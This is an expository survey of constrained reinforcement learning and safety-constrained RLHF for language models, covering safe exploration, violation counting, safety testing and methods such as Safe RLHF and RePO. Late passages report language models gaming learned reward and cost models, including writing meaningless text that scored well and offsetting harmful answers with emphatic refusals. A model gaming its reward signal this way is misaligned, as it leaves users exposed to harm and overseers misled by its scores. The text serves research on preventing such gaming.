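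The simulator may also be wrong about the real world. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about SAH⁵/ε² samples to come within ε of the limit under the worst dynamics in a given set. The paper compares the algorithm's reward only with that of policies that meet the limit in every possible episode, an easier target than the best policy under an expected-cost limit.

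### When one training episode offsets another

Many theorems about constraint violation use the "soft" count, in which an over-cautious episode can offset one that exceeds the budget. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta call this "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020).

Suppose the delivery robot always takes the short route in odd-numbered episodes and the long route in even-numbered ones. Its average reward is 8 and its average cost is 0.01, so regret and violation are both zero. Yet every second policy has an expected cost twice the budget. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier actually oscillate, so the problem is not only a weakness of the proofs.

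The "hard" count adds up only the overshoots, so in this example it grows by 0.01 every two episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proves that one multiplier-based algorithm keeps both regret and violation to about √K under this measure, but the algorithm takes too much computation to be practical.

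The 2024 algorithm is efficient. It rewards randomness in the policy and shrinks λ slightly at every update, which damps the oscillation. Müller and colleagues proved that its regret and violation, counted without cancellation, grow more slowly than K. They assume that some policy stays strictly within every budget, but the agent doesn't have to know which one. In their simulations, algorithms without the damping terms kept accumulating violations.

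Such a bound still allows bad episodes. If the overshoots add up to at most √K over K episodes, the total over 10,000 episodes is at most 100. As many as 1,000 of those episodes could then use policies 0.1 over budget.

### Within budget in every training episode

To avoid all violations, the agent needs a safe policy to start with. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows one such policy and its expected cost, which is below the budget by a margin ξ. The algorithm estimates the costs and transitions from past episodes. It then increases each action's estimated cost by a penalty that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. A new policy has to stay within the budget even with these penalties.

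Penalties alone would discourage the agent from trying anything new. In Bura and colleagues' tests, an earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, kept returning to its baseline for long periods. DOPE counteracts this by adding a reward bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried and planning with the most favourable model that fits the data. With high probability, no policy used during training exceeds the budget, and regret is at most about H³S√(AK)/ξ.

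That bound grows with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence for problems in which rewards, costs and transitions are linear functions of n known features. The method also requires a known policy that is safe by a margin ξ. The agent falls back on this policy only while its estimate of the policy's margin is too uncertain. In a one-step version of the problem, the number of fallbacks grows only with the logarithm of K. The full algorithm keeps every training policy within budget with high probability, and its regret is at most about √(n⁵H⁸K)/ξ.

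These regret bounds can be too large to be useful. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no policy's regret can exceed HK. With ten features, ten steps and a margin of 1, the bound of Kitamura and colleagues drops below HK only after about 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. DOPE's bound does so after about 400 million episodes with 100 states, four actions and the same margin and episode length. However, the safety guarantee applies from the first episode, and DOPE learned much faster in simulations than its bound suggests.

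Vignola and colleagues cover continuous states and actions. Their algorithm starts with a rough model and a known bound B on its error, then draws many random models around that model. Each policy used in training must have an expected cost slightly below the budget in every one of these models. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the real system, so the policy is probably within budget there too. The guarantee also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that some policy is safe by a fixed margin in every model the error bound allows.

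The number of models the proof requires grows exponentially with B² and with the number of state variables. For B = 3 and four state variables, it is at least 197 million at 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer are enough in practice, though the formal guarantee doesn't cover such small samples. They also tested a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car. It started from recorded driving data and stayed within its budget throughout training in three runs.

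In all this work, "safe in every episode" means each policy's *expected* cost is within the budget. The delivery robot could choose its route by coin toss in each of 10,000 training episodes, fall about 100 times, and still have a violation of exactly zero.

### Two identical buttons

A per-step constraint doesn't allow those 100 falls, which makes it much harder to learn anything new. Suppose a robot faces two buttons it has never pressed. One opens a door and the other destroys the robot, and the robot can't observe any difference between them.

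A robot is in a room with two buttons, one of which would destroy it. Until it presses one, its data are the same whether the left or the right button is the destructive one, so if it ever presses a button, the probability q that it presses the left one first is also the same in both cases. That first press destroys it with probability q in one case and 1 − q in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. A robot that has to be safe in both cases can therefore never press either button, however good its algorithm is and however much data it has about the rest of the room.

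Under an expected-cost budget, the robot can experiment. Suppose its destruction costs 1, leaving the buttons alone costs nothing, and the budget is 0.01. The robot can press an unknown button in 1% of episodes and stay within budget even if the button destroys it. Within 300 episodes, it has a 95% chance of pressing one and learning what both do, though it may be destroyed in the process. This explains why DOPE requires only an upper limit on costs and one known policy with slack, meaning an expected cost below the budget. With a budget of zero, no policy has slack, and the robot cannot experiment, just as under a per-step constraint.

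To explore under a per-step constraint, the agent needs a way to judge an action before trying it. Designers usually assume one or more of the following:

- **A known safe action or policy.** The agent always has something safe to do, but this alone doesn't show which other actions are safe.
- **Smoothness.** Similar actions have similar costs, so the agent can extend what it has learned in small steps.
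- **A model.** The designer knows which outcomes each action can have, or limits on them, as barrier filters and shields require.

Suppose a robot has measured a cost of 0.2 at 2 metres per second, the limit is 0.5, and the designer knows that the cost is smooth, changing by at most 0.1 for each metre per second. Every speed up to 5 metres per second is then safe. If the robot then measures a cost of 0.3 at that speed, speeds up to 7 metres per second are safe too.

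The robot can't cross a gap between safe speeds this way. If speeds between 8 and 10 cause dangerous vibrations, it will never discover that 12 is safe. Similarly, Vignola and colleagues' optimality theorem compares the final policy only with policies that can be reached from the starting ones along a continuous path of safe policies.

### Guarantees for per-step constraints

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) summarises what earlier methods assume. Amani and colleagues (2021) and Roknilamouki and colleagues (2025) use known safe actions or policies to satisfy per-step constraints with high probability during training. Shi and colleagues (2023) also require zero violation throughout learning. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, assumes that the agent knows which next states each action can lead to and starts with a known set of safe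 states and actions.

Kitamura and colleagues list a regret of about √(n³H⁴K)/ξ for the algorithm of Roknilamouki and colleagues, which also relies on linear structure. With ten features and ten steps, this is 1,000 times smaller than Kitamura and colleagues' own bound for an expected-cost budget. So a per-step constraint isn't necessarily slower to learn once the agent has a safe action to start from. But the two regrets are measured against different benchmarks, and the best policy under a per-step constraint may earn much less than the best policy under an expected-cost budget.

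The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues presents MASE, a method that works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It estimates the cost of every action along with an error margin, and allows an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. With a limit of 0.5, it allows an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 ± 0.1 but not one with 0.45 ± 0.1. If no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop and receives a penalty for the action that led to that state. The penalty is larger when the estimates are more precise, because the stop is then less likely to have been unnecessary.

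If all the error margins are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, MASE avoids every violation with at least that probability. Wachi and colleagues also proved that a version based on generalized linear models finds a near-optimal policy. In tests on a grid world and Safety Gym, MASE had no violations even during training.

The guarantee requires costs regular enough for the agent to estimate error margins, which rules out the two buttons. It also assumes that the best policy stays below the limit by some margin, and that an emergency stop can return the agent to its starting state from anywhere. A car 30 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second has no such action. For physical systems, assuming that this emergency stop exists can remove the hardest part of the problem, which is staying in the feasible set.

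Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, SVAE, needs much less knowledge. It assumes finite numbers of states and actions and that some safe policy exists from the starting state, but the agent doesn't have to know that policy. SVAE allows an action until the data show that it is unsafe, whereas MASE requires evidence of safety first. SVAE therefore breaks the constraint during training. Zuo and colleagues bound the total excess over all steps, without letting steps below the limit offset those above it.

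The total excess over the cost limit is at most about H√(SAK) + S²AH², and regret is at most about S√(AH³K). If every action that exceeds the limit does so by at least Δ, the bound on the total excess becomes SAH/Δ + S²AH², which grows only logarithmically with K. Violations then almost stop once the agent has committed enough of them to learn which actions exceed the limit.

Dangers that the learner rarely encounters take especially long to find. Suppose an action is harmless in itself but leads with probability 0.1% to a state where the only available action exceeds the limit by 0.5. Recognising the excess takes about 1/0.5² = 4 visits to that state, which take about 4,000 tries of the original action. Zuo and colleagues proved that, for some problems of this kind, no reliable method can recognise the excess in substantially fewer tries.

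The limit in their theorems applies to the *mean* cost of an action in a given state. If a designer records a fall as a random cost of the short route, the route's mean cost is 0.02, and a limit of 0.05 allows the robot to take it every time. If the fall is a separate state whose only action has a cost of 1, SVAE forbids the route after the first fall, because its safety rule works like backward elimination.

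### Checking safety by trial

A designer without prior knowledge can still test a finished policy. Suppose the policy has a probability p of a violation in each episode, independently of the others. It then completes N episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 5%, N must be large enough that a policy with p = 5% would pass at most 5% of the time:

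0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such N is 59, the figure that Bagci and colleagues give. For small p, the answer is close to 3/p:

| Violation rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a violation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |

At one minute per trial, three million trials take a robot 5.7 years of continuous operation. Allowing one violation in the test raises the number of trials needed to show a violation rate below 5% from 59 to 93, and below one in a million from three million to about 4.7 million.

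Running the test is also dangerous, because a policy with a true disaster rate of one in a million has a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster in three million trials. Good policies often fail the test too. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one violation in 59 trials.

The result applies only to the policy tested. An agent that keeps learning changes its policy, so the count has to start again after each update. If a designer tests 100 policies that each have a violation rate of 5%, about five will pass by luck.

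For a one-time disaster with a cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 limits its probability to 1%, so 299 trials without a disaster are enough to show with 95% confidence that the policy is within budget. But a policy that uses most of its budget will have some disasters during the test. If its true rate is 0.9%, the designer needs roughly 25,000 trials for an even chance of showing, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

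A per-step constraint requires a violation probability of exactly zero, which no number of trials can establish. After three million trials without a violation, a violation rate of one in ten million is still plausible.

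## Average and per-answer safety constraints on language models

Developers training a language model to be helpful without causing harm can also choose to limit either the average harm or the harm of each answer. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The user's prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the next state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. Each action has only one possible result, so the only randomness is in which prompts users send and which tokens the model picks.

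Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually scores only finished answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Researchers often treat the whole answer as a single action. The per-step constraint then becomes a per-answer constraint, under which no answer's cost may exceed the limit.

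### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model, a separate network that scores harm. Annotators called an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they also marked which of two answers was more harmful. The cost model learns from both kinds of label. If one answer's cost is 2 higher than another's, the model predicts an 88% chance that people judge it more harmful. A cost of 0 marks the boundary between safe and harmful.

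Dai and colleagues first formulated a per-answer constraint that required a cost of at most 0 for every possible answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they replaced it with a limit on the expected cost over prompts and answers, and trained the model with PPO-Lagrangian.

Researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. From the second round on, they also attacked the model with prompts and added the successful ones to its training data. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model more helpful. Seven fixed penalties, with weights from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse combination of helpfulness and safety than the adjustable multiplier.

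### How safe answers offset harmful ones

A budget of zero bans harmful answers only if costs can't be negative. In Safe RLHF they can be, so a budget of zero permits some harmful answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The answer to one has a cost of −10, and the answer to the other, which is harmful, has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit. If every answer had one of these two costs, up to two thirds of answers could be harmful within the same limit. The language model could even lower its average cost by making a refusal more emphatic, without changing any harmful answer.

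Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". It is a case of averaging over starting situations, made worse by negative costs. To test it, they took a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe according to the cost model. More training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, but training that penalised each unsafe answer did.

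### A penalty for each harmful answer

Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The two answers in the example then have costs of 0 and 5, so their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. RePO divides each training batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains the model for helpfulness alone on the safe answers, and for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost on the unsafe ones. The weight on cost grows with the average excess, up to a cap, and never falls. Peng and colleagues chose this design because a strict per-answer limit is unlikely to meet the Slater condition.

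The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge considered safe. SACPO is another method that limits the average cost.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: cost model | Alpaca-7B: GPT-4 | Llama 3.2-3B: cost model | Llama 3.2-3B: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 23.7 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| SACPO | 80.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

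With Safe RLHF, the average cost on Alpaca-7B was −12.5, far below the limit of 0, yet 9.4% of the answers had a cost above 0. RePO reduced that share to 3.9%, and the reward model rated its answers as slightly more helpful than the original model's. But RePO did not satisfy the per-answer constraint either. Its penalty has an upper limit, so a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer.

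RePO uses the same weight for all prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier, which rises while that example violates its limit. The limits require a high probability of refusal for every harmful prompt and a low probability for every harmless one. Over the worst 5% of test cases, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average constraint. The model refused all the harmful test prompts, and its win rate in a helpfulness test fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average constraint reduced the win rate by 9%.

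Tightening the limit on the average did not achieve the same result when Hounie and colleagues tried it on a different task, ranking search results. The largest violations remained, and the tighter limit mostly improved examples that already met the constraint. Their own method is also limited because its multipliers belong to training examples. Violations were smaller on new examples too, but the paper has no theorem on how well the constraints carry over to them.

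### Confidence about the average

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) keep the limit on average cost but account for errors in measuring that cost. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final test. It trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost, then uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true average. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

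For example, if 4,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10, the 90% confidence upper bound on the average cost is about −0.3, so the model passes a test with a limit of 0. However, if the costs follow a bell curve, about 48% of its answers have a cost above 0. Passing the test therefore gives almost no assurance that a single answer is within the limit.

In 30 trials with δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent and the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one trial for each. Both met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

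The theorem assumes that users send the same mixture of prompts after release as in the test. The guarantee can fail if harmful prompts become more common or if users reword them to avoid a refusal.

### A budget that runs down during an answer

A developer can also constrain a trained model while it generates an answer. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which includes the remaining budget in the state, as Sauté RL does. Costs can't be negative, so a safe sentence can't offset a harmful one. InferenceGuard samples several continuations of a few tokens each and keeps the most promising ones. A small critic uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the budget will last until the end of the answer.

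Ji and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy has a finite expected cost under an infinite penalty for overspending, it stays within budget with probability 1, or "almost surely". This guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which the program only approximates, using a finite penalty, a learned critic and a limited number of samples. With a budget of 10, the program kept 91% of answers within budget for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF.

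Ji and colleagues also considered tracking the budget in two methods that choose one token at a time, but found it ineffective. The remaining budget has no effect until it runs out, and by then it is too late to fix the answer. InferenceGuard looks further ahead by comparing blocks of tokens. If every sampled block fails, it bans the tokens that appeared at each position in those blocks, which forces the next attempts to differ.

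### Constrained decoding as an action mask

Constrained decoding applies an action mask each time the model chooses a token. A program works out which tokens could still lead to a text that follows a given grammar, and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, if the grammar requires a number after "age:", the mask allows digits and blocks letters.

The mask has to look ahead, as in the corridor example. Suppose an answer consists of brackets that must match, with a maximum of six characters. After "(((", the model must start closing them, because a fourth opening bracket would leave only two places for four closing ones. A grammar has exact rules, so a program can calculate this and guarantee that every finished answer is valid. If the mask ignores the length limit, the answer may reach it with brackets still open.

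No comparable grammar defines which texts are harmful. Adding "never" to "Mix bleach with ammonia" turns a dangerous instruction into a warning. A mask that blocks the word "bleach" would block both sentences, and the model could still describe the mixture in other words. The answer "yes" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. To apply backward elimination, a developer would need a rule that classifies every finished text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

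A grammar mask can make an answer less safe. If the required format has a field for instructions but nowhere to put a refusal, the mask blocks the refusal.

A program can enforce an exact limit on each token when it can calculate the quantity being restricted. To reduce the copying of protected text, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits how much more likely a token may be than under a second model that the developer considers safe. Any unused allowance passes to later tokens. Together, the limits ensure that no complete answer is more than eᴷ times as likely as under the safe model, where K is the total budget. With K = 5, a passage that the safe model would write once in a billion answers can appear at most about once in 6.7 million. This guarantee needs no cost model, but the protection it gives depends on how safe the second model is.

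### Where results stand in 2026

The average limit is still the usual starting point. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to conversations with no fixed end and proves that its algorithms converge to the best policy. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training to satisfy the harmlessness constraints with high probability, including the altered policies the algorithm tries to collect feedback.

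*Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets two average budgets for models that answer questions about images. One limits harmful help on harmful prompts, and the other limits refusals on benign prompts. Without the refusal budget, a model could meet the harm budget by refusing everything. The cost in each budget is a probability, which can't be negative, so Markov's inequality applies. If the average probability of harmful help is at most 5%, then no more than 10% of the answers to harmful prompts can have a 50% or higher probability of being harmful help.

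*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model's costs with the original model's at each percentile, from the safest answers to the most harmful. Its method, RAD, requires a minimum total improvement and can give more weight to the most harmful answers. The cost model classified 97% of answers as safe when RAD weighted the worst answers as CVaR does, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for RAD with equal weights. However, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF.

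RAD's constraint counts only the percentiles that improve, so a large improvement at one percentile can hide a decline at another. The gain was also less clear when an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared answers to a separate set of adversarial prompts. It preferred the CVaR version's answer in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25%, and rated the rest as ties.

A per-answer penalty can also help after training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) generates ten answers to a prompt and picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the limit. More than 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. If all ten answers are harmful, the method still picks one of them.

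These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the papers use different models, prompts and judges. When a trained model does the judging, the share of Safe RLHF's answers rated safe ranges from 60% to 93% across the papers. Most of the experiments used models with seven billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading systems.

### A safe score can hide a harmful answer

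A guarantee about a learned cost, whether it applies to the average or to every answer, covers only the cost model's score, which can differ from human judgments of safety. When Dai and colleagues tested their cost models against human safety labels, the one trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of test answers correctly.

Suppose 10% of a model's candidate answers are harmful, and the cost model misclassifies 14% of the harmful answers and 14% of the harmless ones. If the developer releases only answers that the cost model scores at 0 or below, every released answer satisfies the per-answer constraint, but 1.8% of the released answers are harmful. A stricter threshold would block more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones.

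Training can make the problem worse, because it favours answers with a high reward and a low cost, including those that the reward and cost models score wrongly. Peng and colleagues had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully to keep the language model from writing meaningless text that scored well. A constraint on refusals, like that of Hounie and colleagues, avoids the cost model during training but still depends on correct labels for the harmful prompts.

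Testing more answers with the same cost model gives a more precise average score but doesn't reveal the cost model's mistakes. Finding those requires a separate judge, such as the people who labelled the answers in the Safe RLHF study. Even people often disagree about harm. In that study, annotators agreed on safety only 67% of the time.
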